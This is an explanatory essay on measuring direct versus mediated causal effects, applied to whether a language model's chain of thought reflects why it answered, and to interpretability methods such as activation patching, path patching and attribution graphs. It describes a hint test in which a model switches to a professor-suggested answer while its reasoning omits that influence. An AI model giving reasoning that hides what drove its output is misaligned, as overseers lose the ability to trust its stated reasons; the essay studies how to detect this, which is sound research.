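# Direct and Mediated Pathways: Which One Is a Model's Reason for Its Output?

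## One influence, two routes, and how their effects are measured

A cause can change an outcome directly, and it can also change an intermediate step that then changes the outcome. For example, a drug acts on a disease, but it also gives some patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, and the aspirin may act on the disease too. Epidemiologists, statisticians and philosophers have tried for decades to tell these two pathways apart, mostly with people as their subjects. Researchers who study large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have borrowed the same tools because many of these models write out some reasoning before they answer. A sentence in the prompt can therefore change the answer through the written reasoning, directly, or both. People disagree about which of these routes counts as the model's reason for its answer. The dispute is partly philosophical, but two people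 can also disagree simply because they have measured different quantities.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) includes a multiple-choice question that asks which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. When the question stands alone, the model picks the correct answer, A (Mississippian). When Chua and Evans add a sentence saying, in effect, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B (Hohokam), the model writes out its reasoning and answers B. The paper prints two such responses. In one, the model reasons that Mississippian fits best, then considers the professor's choice, gives it weight and concludes B. In the other, the model connects the Hohokam with temple mounds, maize and squash, and concludes B without mentioning the professor.

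The silent response is puzzling because the professor's sentence could have affected the answer in two ways. It may have made the model more likely to write a case for the Hohokam, and the model then answered in line with that case. Or the sentence, which was still in the prompt when the model answered, may have produced B directly, whatever the reasoning contained. Both may also have happened, and the wording of the response doesn't show which explanation is right.

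A chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought, or any other stated reason, faithful when it matches what produced the output. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) adopts Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg's definition of faithfulness as alignment between an explanation and the model's true reasoning process. Almost anyone can accept this definition because it doesn't specify what alignment consists of. Chua and Evans check one aspect of alignment with a hint test. They add a hint, select the cases where the answer switches to the hinted option, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint's influence. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead calls reasoning faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the chain of thought, and unfaithful when a direct shortcut from prompt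 to answer bypasses it. If the false claim about the Hohokam carried all of the hint's influence, the response that doesn't mention that influence fails the hint test but meets the second criterion. Researchers have to measure the influence along each route to find out whether the claim carried all of it.

### Variables, interventions and a baseline

In a causal graph, each dot is a variable and each arrow runs from one variable to another that it affects. The professor case needs three variables. The hint, X, is the influence whose effect a researcher wants to trace. It is 1 when the professor's sentence is in the prompt and 0 when it is absent. The chain of thought, M, is the mediator, which the influence changes and which in turn changes the output. The outcome, Y, is the probability that the model answers B. Arrows run from X to M, from M to Y, and directly from X to Y. The path through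 M is the mediated route. The direct route, drawn as a single arrow, includes every path from the hint to the answer that does not pass through the chain of thought.

Even along a direct arrow, the hint's influence on the answer passes through many layers of computation inside the network. Weinberger points out in *Path-Specific Effects*, a philosophical study of causes that work along several paths, that "direct" and "indirect" are relative to the graph a researcher has drawn. If the researcher replaces the chain of thought as mediator with an internal feature, a pattern of activity in the network that corresponds to some concept, part of what counted as direct is now mediated, though the model has not changed.

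An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. Deleting the professor's sentence is an intervention on X, and giving the model different reasoning before it answers is an intervention on M. For mediators inside the network, the equivalent is patching, which replaces an internal value in one run with its value from another run. Every effect is a difference between two such set-ups, so measuring it requires a baseline for comparison. The obvious baseline in the professor case is the same question without the professor's sentence.

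### The effects in symbols and in words

Y(x, m) is the probability that the model answers B after text m, where x is 1 if the hint is in the prompt and 0 if it isn't. M(0) is the text the model produces without the hint, and M(1) is the text it produces with it. Y(1, M(0)) is then the probability of B when the hint is in the prompt but the model has to answer after the text it would have written without the hint.

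The total effect is the plain before-and-after difference:

TE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

An ordinary experiment measures the hint's total effect by adding the hint, letting everything downstream respond, and comparing the model's answers with and without it. This comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came through each route.

The controlled direct effect takes the text out of play:

CDE(m) = Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

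To measure a controlled direct effect, the experimenter supplies the same text m in both runs and switches only the hint. Because the text is fixed, any remaining difference in the output comes from the hint's influence outside the text. The weakness of this measure is that each choice of m defines a separate effect. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making chains of thought more faithful, uses a yes-or-no version. It keeps the chain of thought, changes the question, and counts how often the answer changes. A low count indicates higher faithfulness.

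The natural direct effect removes the free choice of m by taking the text from the baseline:

NDE = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

The hint goes in, but the model answers after exactly the text it would have written without the hint. The natural indirect effect switches the other variable:

NIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

Now the hint stays out, and the model answers after the text that the hint would have produced.

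The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave these definitions their standard form. His *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001) includes an example in which the natural and controlled direct effects differ. A patient takes aspirin if and only if a doctor gives him a certain drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. If his aspirin is held at its untreated level, which is zero, the drug does nothing, so its natural direct effect is zero. If his aspirin is fixed at some positive dose, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. Pearl calls the controlled question prescriptive because it concerns what would happen if somebody imposed a dose on everyone. He calls the natural question descriptive because it concerns what the drug does given the aspirin patients would take anyway. "Why did this model answer B?" looks more like a descriptive question than a prescriptive one,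 which is a fair reason to prefer natural effects when the topic is a model's reasons.

On Pearl's account, there is no controlled indirect effect, because isolating the mediated route by holding variables fixed would require fixing something on the direct route, and a bare arrow from X to Y has no variable to fix. *CASE* reports a quantity under that name by keeping the question the same, changing the chain of thought and counting how many answers change. This is a good measure of how strongly the text affects the answer, but it covers only the second half of the mediated route. It leaves out whether the question, or a hint in it, would have changed the text in that way. The natural indirect effect includes this by using M(1), the text that the hint did produce.

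Before Pearl, Robins and Greenland (1992) had worked on separating the two kinds of effect in an epidemiology paper, *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, trace the natural direct effect to that paper, where it was called the "pure" direct effect. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland in his footnotes with essentially the same criterion. He added a general notation for structural models, a reading of indirect effects that works without fixing variables on the other paths, and an extension to any chosen set of paths.

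### Why the parts do not always add up

In the simplest models the whole business is easy. Let M be a number, say the count of sentences in the reasoning that favour B, and let both arrows be linear:

M = aX + U_M

Y = bM + cX + U_Y

The U terms stand for everything else that affects each variable. Switching the hint on raises M by a, and each unit of M raises Y by b, so the mediated route contributes ab. The direct route contributes c, which makes the total effect ab + c. The hint adds c whichever text the experimenter holds fixed, so the controlled and natural direct effects are equal. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect gives the mediated effect.

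Now let the hint count for more when the text already argues for B. That is an interaction, and it adds a term to the second equation:

Y = bM + cX + dXM + U_Y

When the text is held at m, switching on the hint adds c + dm through the direct route, so the direct effect now depends on m. If the model's text has the value m₀ without the hint and m₀ + a with it, the natural direct effect is c + dm₀, the natural indirect effect is still ab, and the total effect is c + dm₀ + ab + ad. The last term, ad, is the joint part of the total effect, which appears only when both routes are active.

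The joint part can be the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* retells an example from *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug cures people by activating certain proteins in the body and then attacking the disease together with them. The drug does nothing without the activated proteins, so its natural direct effect is zero. Its natural indirect effect is also zero, because the activated proteins do nothing without the drug.

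For comparison, the rest of this report uses an invented version of the professor case with round numbers. Each cell gives the probability that the model answers B.

| | After the text it writes without the hint | After the text it writes with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Hint absent from the prompt | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Hint present in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect, from the top left cell to the bottom right, is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. The natural direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the natural indirect effect is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30. These add up to 0.50, and the remaining 0.30 is the joint part. A plausible explanation is that the professor's opinion and a mediocre argument for the Hohokam sway the model a little on their own, but an argument that agrees with the professor sways it a lot.

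How much of the 0.80 went through the reasoning depends on which route the joint part is assigned to. If it is counted as mediated, the split is 0.20 direct and 0.60 mediated, and the chain of thought carried three quarters of the hint's influence. If it is counted as direct, the split is 0.50 direct and 0.30 mediated, and most of the influence bypassed the chain of thought. Both splits add up to 0.80 and use the same four measurements, so no further experiment of this kind could show that either is wrong.

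### Sufficient and necessary effects

Weinberger calls these two measures the sufficient effect and the necessary effect. A route's sufficient effect is the change it produces from the baseline while the other route stays at its baseline state. Its necessary effect is the change lost when that route alone is turned off, starting from the run in which both are active. In the professor case, the direct route's sufficient effect is a rise of 0.20 in the probability of B, from 0.10 to 0.30. Its necessary effect is 0.50, because removing the hint from the prompt while leaving the hinted text in place lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.40.

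The total effect equals the sufficient effect of one route plus the necessary effect of the other. Weinberger describes the second route as supplying the part of the total that the first does not. In the example, the direct route has a sufficient effect of 0.20 and the mediated route has a necessary effect of 0.60. If the mediated route is taken first, its sufficient effect is 0.30 and the direct route's necessary effect is 0.50. Pearl had already proved the same relation in another form, in which the total effect equals the indirect effect minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change in the example goes from hint to no hint while the hinted text is held in place. Its direct effect is −0.50, so the total effect is 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80.

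Terminology in this field is inconsistent, which has caused confusion. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity that equals 0.60 in the example, while Pearl uses it for the quantity that equals 0.30. A reader who compares percentages from the two traditions may therefore be comparing different things.

| Comparison | Value | Pearl | Robins and Greenland | Weinberger |
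|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.20 | natural direct | pure direct | sufficient direct |
| Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | 0.30 | natural indirect | pure indirect | sufficient indirect |
| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(1)) | 0.50 | minus the natural direct effect of the reverse change | total direct | necessary direct |
| Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) | 0.60 | minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change | total indirect | necessary indirect |

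The mediated route is stronger than the direct route on the probability scale, whether both are compared on the sufficient measure or both on the necessary measure, even when the share of the effect assigned to each route depends on the measure. The difference is 0.10 on both the sufficient measure (0.30 against 0.20) and the necessary measure (0.60 against 0.50), because moving from sufficient to necessary adds the joint part to both routes. Splitting the joint part evenly gives 0.35 for the direct route and 0.45 for the mediated route. This keeps the same order, but the even split is a convention that doesn't correspond to any single comparison between runs.

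The joint part can also be negative. Suppose the hint alone would raise the probability of B to 0.90, the hinted text alone would do the same, and both together would raise it no higher. Each route is then sufficient for the full increase of 0.80, so adding their effects would count the same increase twice. Neither route is necessary, because the other produces the full increase without it. An experimenter who removed only one route at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the hint's direct action nor the reasoning matters.

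Even the sign of the joint part depends on the scale. Steen and Vansteelandt note that one can express effects as ratios, in which case the parts multiply. In the professor case, the hint alone triples the probability of B, from 0.10 to 0.30, and the hinted text alone quadruples it. If the two worked independently on the ratio scale, together they would raise it twelvefold, but they raise it only ninefold. So routes that reinforce each other when a researcher subtracts probabilities weaken each other when the researcher divides them. I doubt that the model's reasons depend on the choice between subtraction and division, so I would be somewhat cautious about any argument that relies heavily on the size of an interaction.

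Weinberger advises against thinking of the total effect as something to divide among the paths. On his account, an effect along a path is the way that path would transmit a particular change if the other paths did not transmit it. Where the routes interact, their contributions do not fully separate, even if a decomposition sums correctly. Still, the distinction between sufficient and necessary effects is useful because they answer different questions. A researcher with an unhinted run may want to know what a hint could do through the reasoning alone, which is the sufficient indirect effect. If the run was hinted and the model has already answered B, the question may be whether that answer would have survived a change in the reasoning, and this calls for the necessary indirect effect. Disputes about a model's reason for an answer it has given usually concern the second question.

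### Paths with more than one step

The chain of thought can be split into several nodes in the graph. Let Z be its opening lines and W its later lines. The hint can then affect the answer along four paths: directly, through Z only, through W only, or through Z and then W. A path-specific effect is the effect that changing the hint would have on the answer if the change were passed along only a chosen set of these paths.

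Pearl defines a path-specific effect by changing the values that each variable in the model receives. Each variable is a function of the variables that point to it. If an arrow is on a selected path, the function receives the current value of the variable at the arrow's start. Otherwise, it receives the value that variable would have had at baseline. The path-specific effect is the total effect of the influence in this modified model. With one mediator, the natural direct effect is the special case in which the direct arrow is selected, and the natural indirect effect is the case in which the path through the mediator is selected.

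Consider the path from the hint through the opening lines and then the later lines to the answer. In symbols its effect is

Y(0, Z(0), W(0, Z(1))) − Y(0, Z(0), W(0, Z(0)))

To measure this, an experimenter first has the model write its opening lines with the hint. The experimenter then places those lines after the prompt without the hint and has the model continue, which produces the later lines W(0, Z(1)). Finally, the experimenter replaces the hinted opening with the one the model writes without the hint, keeps the new later lines, and has the model answer. Any change in the answer comes from the hint only through the opening lines' effect on the later lines.

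The recipe uses the opening lines in their hinted state while the model writes the later lines, and in their unhinted state when the model answers. Statisticians call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who gives one statement and then has to retract it. An experimenter can easily create this double role in text by cutting and pasting, but can't create it in a human being.

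### What human studies cannot measure and a rerun can

Steen and Vansteelandt use a trial called the Job Search Intervention Study to illustrate the difficulty in humans. The organisers randomly assigned 1,249 unemployed people to an offer of job-search workshops and another 552 to a booklet of tips, then looked at symptoms of depression. The workshops might improve mood by getting people back into work. They might also raise people's confidence in their abilities, which could help them find work and also lift their mood even without a job. To isolate the part of the workshops' effect that runs through re-employment, a researcher would need participants whose confidence was at its workshop level in its influence on finding work and at its booklet level in its direct influence on mood, or the reverse, and no study design can produce such participants.

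The natural direct effect is hard to measure even with a single mediator, because it involves Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment when the mediator has the value it would have without treatment. A doctor can observe that mediator value only by leaving the patient untreated, and then can't observe the same patient's outcome under treatment. Robins and Greenland showed that a crossover trial, in which each person goes through both conditions, does not solve this problem without special assumptions. If the exposure and the mediator interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomises both cannot separate the direct and indirect effects.

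The usual way out is an assumption. If the outcome under any fixed treatment and mediator value is statistically independent of the mediator value the same person would have had under the other treatment, Pearl showed that randomised data suffice. In the simplest case the formula is a weighted average:

NDE = Σ over m of [E(Y | X = 1, M = m) − E(Y | X = 0, M = m)] × P(M = m | X = 0)

Each bracket is a controlled direct effect, weighted by how often its mediator value occurs at baseline. The independence assumption is a problem because it links two incompatible worlds. Robins and Richardson construct a case in which the assumption gives a false value for the natural direct effect, even though every prediction that an experiment on the three variables could check is true. Naimi and colleagues (2014) describe a long-standing debate over whether such effects are worth estimating in public health.

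With a recanting witness, even the independence assumption is not enough to estimate path-specific effects from observed data. Statisticians have devised substitutes that can be estimated, which replace the witness's second value with a random draw from the right distribution. In *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects*, Le, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran simulations across 320 settings to test how well one such substitute matches the original effects. The substitute ranked the paths differently in 15 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the scenario, and got the direction of an effect wrong in 5 to 43 per cent. The results depended heavily on how a person's two counterfactual values correlate, which nobody can observe.

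These limits don't apply to a researcher who can run the model. Zaman and Srivastava take a question with and without the hint, and a chain of thought from each version, and compute the probability of the hinted answer for both matched and mixed pairs. To compute Y(1, M(0)), they give the model the hinted prompt followed by the unhinted reasoning, which is an ordinary input. Robins and Richardson had shown that a natural direct effect can be studied by experiment if the treatment can be split into separate variables, one for each route. A language model allows this split because the experimenter can show it one prompt while it writes its reasoning and another while it answers. Pearl's independence assumption can also be justified when the whole chain of thought is the mediator, because the answer step depends only on the prompt and the text, and the random draws that picked the text have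 no further influence.

Models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so M(0) is a distribution over possible texts. An experimenter can average over many samples using the weighted formula, or remove the randomness, as Zaman and Srivastava do in their basic set-up by having the model always take the most likely next word. For paths with a recanting witness, averaging over separate samples can hide the same unobserved correlation that complicates the human studies, so the experimenter has to fix the random draws across runs to determine it.

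Rerunning the model does not settle which baseline to use, however. "Without the hint" could mean a prompt that omits the professor, one in which the professor has no opinion, or one in which the professor favours A. With the last baseline, part of the measured effect comes from removing the professor's push towards A. The chain of thought also needs a baseline. A common check, used by both *CASE* and Zaman and Srivastava, replaces all of it with an ellipsis. The model would not have written an ellipsis without the hint, so the check does not measure a natural indirect effect, and the ellipsis may change the answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. If the baseline is instead the reasoning the model writes without the hint, and that reasoning ends by choosing A, the model may simply repeat A. This would make the hint's direct effect look weak even if it would have been strong after more open-ended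 reasoning.

The measured effects also depend on whether the comparison starts from the unhinted or the hinted run. Zaman and Srivastava define both of their effects from the unhinted run, which makes both sufficient effects, and neither includes any interaction between the routes. On the invented numbers, their method would give 0.20 and 0.30. Starting from the hinted run and removing the hint's influence from one route at a time would give 0.50 and 0.60. Weinberger describes the starting point as a choice of default values and leaves open whether such defaults are a matter of convenience or reflect something deeper about causation. A deployed model has no obvious default, since nearly every prompt contains many influences and there is no natural state without any.

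### Four answers

Even after a researcher has fixed a baseline and filled in all four cells, people can disagree about which route is the model's reason for answering B. Those who count the whole influence say the hint is the reason if it changed the answer by any route. Those who count only the direct route say the hint is a reason only to the extent that it affects the answer without going through the reasoning text. Those who look to the intermediate step say the reason is whatever the hint produced and the answer then depended on, such as the claim about the Hohokam, while the hint only explains how that step arose. Those who tie reasons to considerations say no causal route is enough by itself, and that the hint or the claim is a reason only if it worked in the model as something that counts in favour of B.

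## Separating the routes inside a network

A researcher who swaps one chain of thought for another treats everything else between the prompt and the answer as a single path, though inside the network it consists of a huge number of routes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their outputs, have developed ways to change what travels along some of these routes while leaving the others alone. Most of these methods measure a "direct effect", but the definition varies, so the same piece of computation can have different direct effects under different methods.

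### The residual stream

Nearly all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each one. A layer reads this list, computes something from it and adds the result back, so the list is a running sum of what all the earlier layers have written. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Layer i updates it by

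xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ comes from the layer's attention heads and mᵢ from its MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head carries information between tokens. It computes a query at the current token and a key at each token up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies of that token's value, a vector holding the content that the head moves. The MLP works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the sum at the final token into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token.

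An attention head in layer 3 adds its output to the residual stream. That output is still part of the sum after the last layer, so it can raise or lower a logit directly. Later components also take it as input, so the head also affects the logits indirectly, through what those components add to the stream.

### Activation patching

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes a sentence with a missing name. Mary and John go to a shop, and John then hands a drink to someone. The model has to name that person, and the right answer is "Mary". The paper's main measure, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one, averages 3.56.

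Activation patching tests one component at a time. The experimenter runs the model on the sentence about Mary and John and on a matching sentence with three unrelated names. They then repeat the first run with one head's output copied from the second, and the model recomputes everything after that head. If the logit difference falls a lot, the head was carrying much of the information about the names. But the fall combines the head's effects along every route out of it, so the experimenter can't tell from it where the information went next.

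The experimenter can also work in the other direction, starting from the sentence with unrelated names and copying in the head's output from the Mary and John run. Interpretability researchers call this denoising, and the first direction noising. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that denoising measures the sufficient effect of the route through the component, while noising measures its necessary effect, which includes the joint part. In the invented professor case, with the chain of thought as the component, denoising would give 0.30 and noising 0.60.

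The two directions usually disagree because the residual stream carries other information about the changed prompt past the patched head, and later layers combine that information with the head's contribution nonlinearly. If later layers only added the two, the directions would agree. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show that the size of the joint part depends on how far changing the prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything that bypasses the component, and how sharply the later computation curves between the two states.

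Noising and denoising rank GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996) when the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. The correlation falls to 0.509 on the Mary and John task with three unrelated names as the comparison, and it is as low as 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. Two researchers could therefore patch the same heads on the same prompts and disagree about which ones matter just because they started from different runs. This problem hardly appears in the small models that researchers build by hand to test these methods. The joint part was practically zero everywhere in 99 of 129 such models, so success on them is weak evidence that a method separates routes properly in a real language model.

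### Path patching

To find out where a head's influence goes next, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. The experimenter picks a sender, which is one attention head, and a set of receivers, which can be the inputs to certain later heads or the final state of the residual stream. The method takes four forward passes, each a complete run of the model over a prompt:

1. Run the model on the sentence with unrelated names and record what every head writes.
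2. Do the same for the original sentence.
3. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the first pass and freeze every other head at its output from the second. The MLPs and the normalisation steps recompute. Record what would arrive at the receivers.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receivers to the recorded values. Everything after them recomputes, and the experimenter reads off the new logit difference.

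The frozen heads in the third pass separate the routes by blocking any effect the sender would normally have on the receiver through an intermediate head. The remaining effect travels along the residual stream, and MLPs may process it on the way. Wang and colleagues use "direct effect" to mean an effect that no other attention head has passed on.

They first made the final state of the residual stream the receiver. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect, and three of these, which they named name movers, turned out to copy "Mary" to the output. The next step was to use the name movers' queries as receivers. This picked out four earlier heads that steer the name movers away from "John", and so affect the answer by changing where other heads attend. Working backwards in this way, Wang and colleagues arrived at a circuit of 26 heads that keeps 87 per cent of the logit difference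 when they knock out all the others. (Some of the 26 take over only when the usual heads are missing, which complicates any measure based on removal.)

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) defines the direct effect more strictly, as the effect of changing a component's contribution only in the final sum while every later layer's output stays fixed. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. If a later MLP amplifies what a head wrote, this method counts the amplified part as indirect, whereas Wang and colleagues count it as direct. The subtraction also assigns the whole joint part to the indirect route.

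### One copy of the input for each path

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and its receivers to any set of paths from input to output. Their running example is a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to the running sum. After the first layer the sum is f₀(x) + x. The second layer reads that sum and adds to it, so the output is

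f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each appearance its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

The copy x₃ goes through both layers, x₂ through the second only, x₁ through the first only, and x₀ through neither. When all four copies are equal, the network is equivalent to the original. To change one path alone, the experimenter changes that path's copy and leaves the other three as they were.

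Suppose f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input, and that x is 1 in the original run and 0 in the comparison run. The original output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Setting only x₃ to 0 lowers it to 4, a drop of 8. Setting only x₂ to 0 gives a drop of 5, and the other two paths give drops of 2 and 1. The four drops add up to 16, but setting every copy to 0 lowers the output by only 12. The extra 4 arises because f₁ squares the sum of what it receives through x₂ and x₃, which are 1 and 2. That square includes the term 2 × 1 × 2 = 4, which becomes 0 when either path is removed, so the separate drops count it twice.

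When x₃ is changed and x₁ is not, the first layer has one value as input to the second layer and another in its contribution to the output. This is the double role of the recanting witness, which no study of human beings can arrange. In a network, it only takes a second copy of the first layer's computation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result matches a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. But the number of paths doubles with each stage. GPT-2 small has 24 stages if each attention layer and each MLP counts as one, which makes nearly 17 million paths even without distinguishing individual heads or tokens.

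### What happened when the indirect paths were missing

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the method to test a well-known explanation of how transformers repeat text. If "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text and the current token is "N", a model assigns a much higher probability to "athan" as the next token. In this explanation, two attention heads produce the behaviour together. A previous-token head in the first layer records at the position of "athan" that the preceding token was "N". An induction head in the next layer has a query at the second "N" that matches this information, so it attends to "athan" and copies it.

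The test used a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads in each and no MLPs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned the account into three claims about which paths matter, one for each kind of input to the induction heads. The value should come straight from the token to be copied, and the query straight from the current token. The key should come through the previous-token head. They then fed unrelated text into every path to the induction heads that a claim left out, and measured how much the model's loss on the actual next token changed. (The loss is higher the less probable the model made that token.) The score is

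proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the left-out paths altered) ÷ (average change with all paths through the induction heads altered)

A score of 100 per cent means that the left-out paths made no difference on any token, while 0 per cent means that the claim is no better than assuming the induction heads don't matter at all.

| Claim about the induction heads' inputs | Initial paths | After the first refinement |
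|---|---|---|
| Value | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| Query | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| Key | 53.3% | 55.8% |
| All three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

The textbook account, taken as a complete list of the paths, explained little more than a quarter of the effect. The refinement that raised this to 48.6 per cent consisted mostly of restoring indirect paths. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, and so write a transformed copy of it into the residual stream. The induction heads had apparently learned to use these copies as well as the original. For the value and query claims, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore added the paths from the same token through each first-layer head, which improved both scores by more than 20 points.

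The initial claims identified the token that mattered but were wrong about how its influence travelled. A network can send the same information along a direct path and an indirect one, so anyone who treats the direct path as the real one and measures only that path may miss a large part of what the information does. Two further refinements brought the score to 73.5 per cent. One allowed the heads to match several recent tokens instead of one. The other accounted for one head's separate tendency to repeat words that have already appeared, whether or not the preceding token matches.

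Even a high score shows only that the listed paths are sufficient to explain the output, and a complete list may be much longer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote among identical voters. Any group of paths containing a majority explains the output perfectly, so an explanation can score 100 per cent while leaving out nearly half the voters.

The comparison input also affects which routes appear to matter. In another experiment, GPT-2 small received "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen, and it wrote another number 88.1 per cent of the time. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues corrupted the input to one head with random noise, this fell to 82.5 per cent, but when they substituted a different number, it stayed at 88.0. The head probably helps the model recognise that a number is present, whichever number it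 is, and noise removes that information while a different number preserves it. The head is therefore on the route that explains why the model writes a number at all, but not why it writes a particular one.

Choosing paths by hand is slow, so researchers have partly automated it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a procedure called ACDC that works backwards from the output. It patches each connection in turn, deletes those whose effect on a chosen measure is below a threshold, and then tests the connections that feed into the ones it keeps. *APP* (2025), which speeds up path patching by pruning heads first, notes that circuits found automatically can be noisy and can omit components that push against the model's answer. Applying a threshold to single connections can also miss routes that substitute for each other.

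### Attribution graphs

Heads and layers are large units, and each does many unrelated jobs. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trace routes between smaller units called features. They train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using these features, only a small fraction of which are active at any token. Many features correspond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital" or a tendency to write a particular token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

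For a single prompt, they then build an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate output tokens and some error terms that make up for the transcoder's mistakes. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is how strongly the source is active and w(s→t) is how much each unit of that activity adds to the target's input. If a feature is active at 4 and the connection has strength 0.5, the edge is worth 2. The strength sums over every path from source to target that uses only the residual stream and the value-copying side of attention heads. A path that passes through a third feature appears in the graph as two edges.

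For this arithmetic to work, Ameisen and colleagues have to remove the nonlinear steps between features. They replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and they fix the attention patterns, which record how much each head attends to each token, and the normalisation denominators at their values on the prompt. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, without the joint part that complicates patching. Some of the model's nonlinearity remains in the threshold at which a feature becomes active, and some in the attention patterns that the graph treats as fixed.

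In the first example, the model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for writing the right initial in the right place. These promote a "say DAG" feature group, which raises the logit of "DAG". The word features also have direct edges to that logit, so "Digital" contributes to the output both directly and through intermediate features.

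Ameisen and colleagues checked the chain by intervening on the model. They suppressed the "Analytics" features over a range of layers and kept the suppression from affecting MLPs within that range. Most of these features' influence should run through intermediate groups that start at layer 13. As expected, the effect on "DAG" weakened when the range extended to cover those groups, because the intermediate features could no longer respond. More generally, a score that counts all the paths from a feature to the output predicted the effect of removing the feature much better than its direct edge alone did.

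Other groups have since applied and tested the method. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes such graphs for the Qwen-3 family of open models in a minute or two, even at 14 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* broadly confirms that the transcoders find meaningful structure, but hints that different versions break a mechanism down differently. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace circuits through the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features, and find them about as sparse as circuits built from one of the standard kinds of learned feature.

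### The missing attention circuits

Freezing attention leaves out any influence a word has by changing where heads attend. In the acronym graph, the word "National" has almost no effect, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly in this way. They also describe cases where the omission makes a graph nearly useless. When a model answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the list of options. It doesn't show how the model picked B over A and C, because that happened when certain heads attended to B and not the other options.

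The gap matters for hint tests because they often use multiple-choice questions. A professor's opinion could change the answer by redirecting attention to option B, but a graph with frozen attention would show only that B's letter reached the output. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports a similar case, in which a statement placed before a question changed the model's answer largely by changing which option the relevant heads attended to.

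*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) fills part of the gap. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, each approximately a sum of features. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into contributions from pairs of features, one at each token. In the war question, the heads that select an answer respond to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed that feature on B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed accordingly. This part of the method explains a head's raw scores, but working out why the head attended to one token rather than the others still takes manual inspection.

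Kamath and colleagues wanted to know which attention heads carried each edge. In the original graphs, an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible chains of heads along it grows exponentially with the number of layers it spans. They avoid this by placing features on the residual stream at every layer, so that no edge crosses more than one layer of attention. However, edges through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt in question.

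Other approaches address attention directly. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, now offers graphs from the research group OpenMOSS in which parts of the attention computation appear as separate nodes. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) trains a model further until it uses less than 0.5 per cent of its attention connections, with no loss of performance on its original training data. The resulting circuits have up to a hundred times fewer edges. But frozen attention is still common. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, builds attribution graphs for an image generator with attention frozen and leaves explaining attention to future work.

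### Direct relative to which graph?

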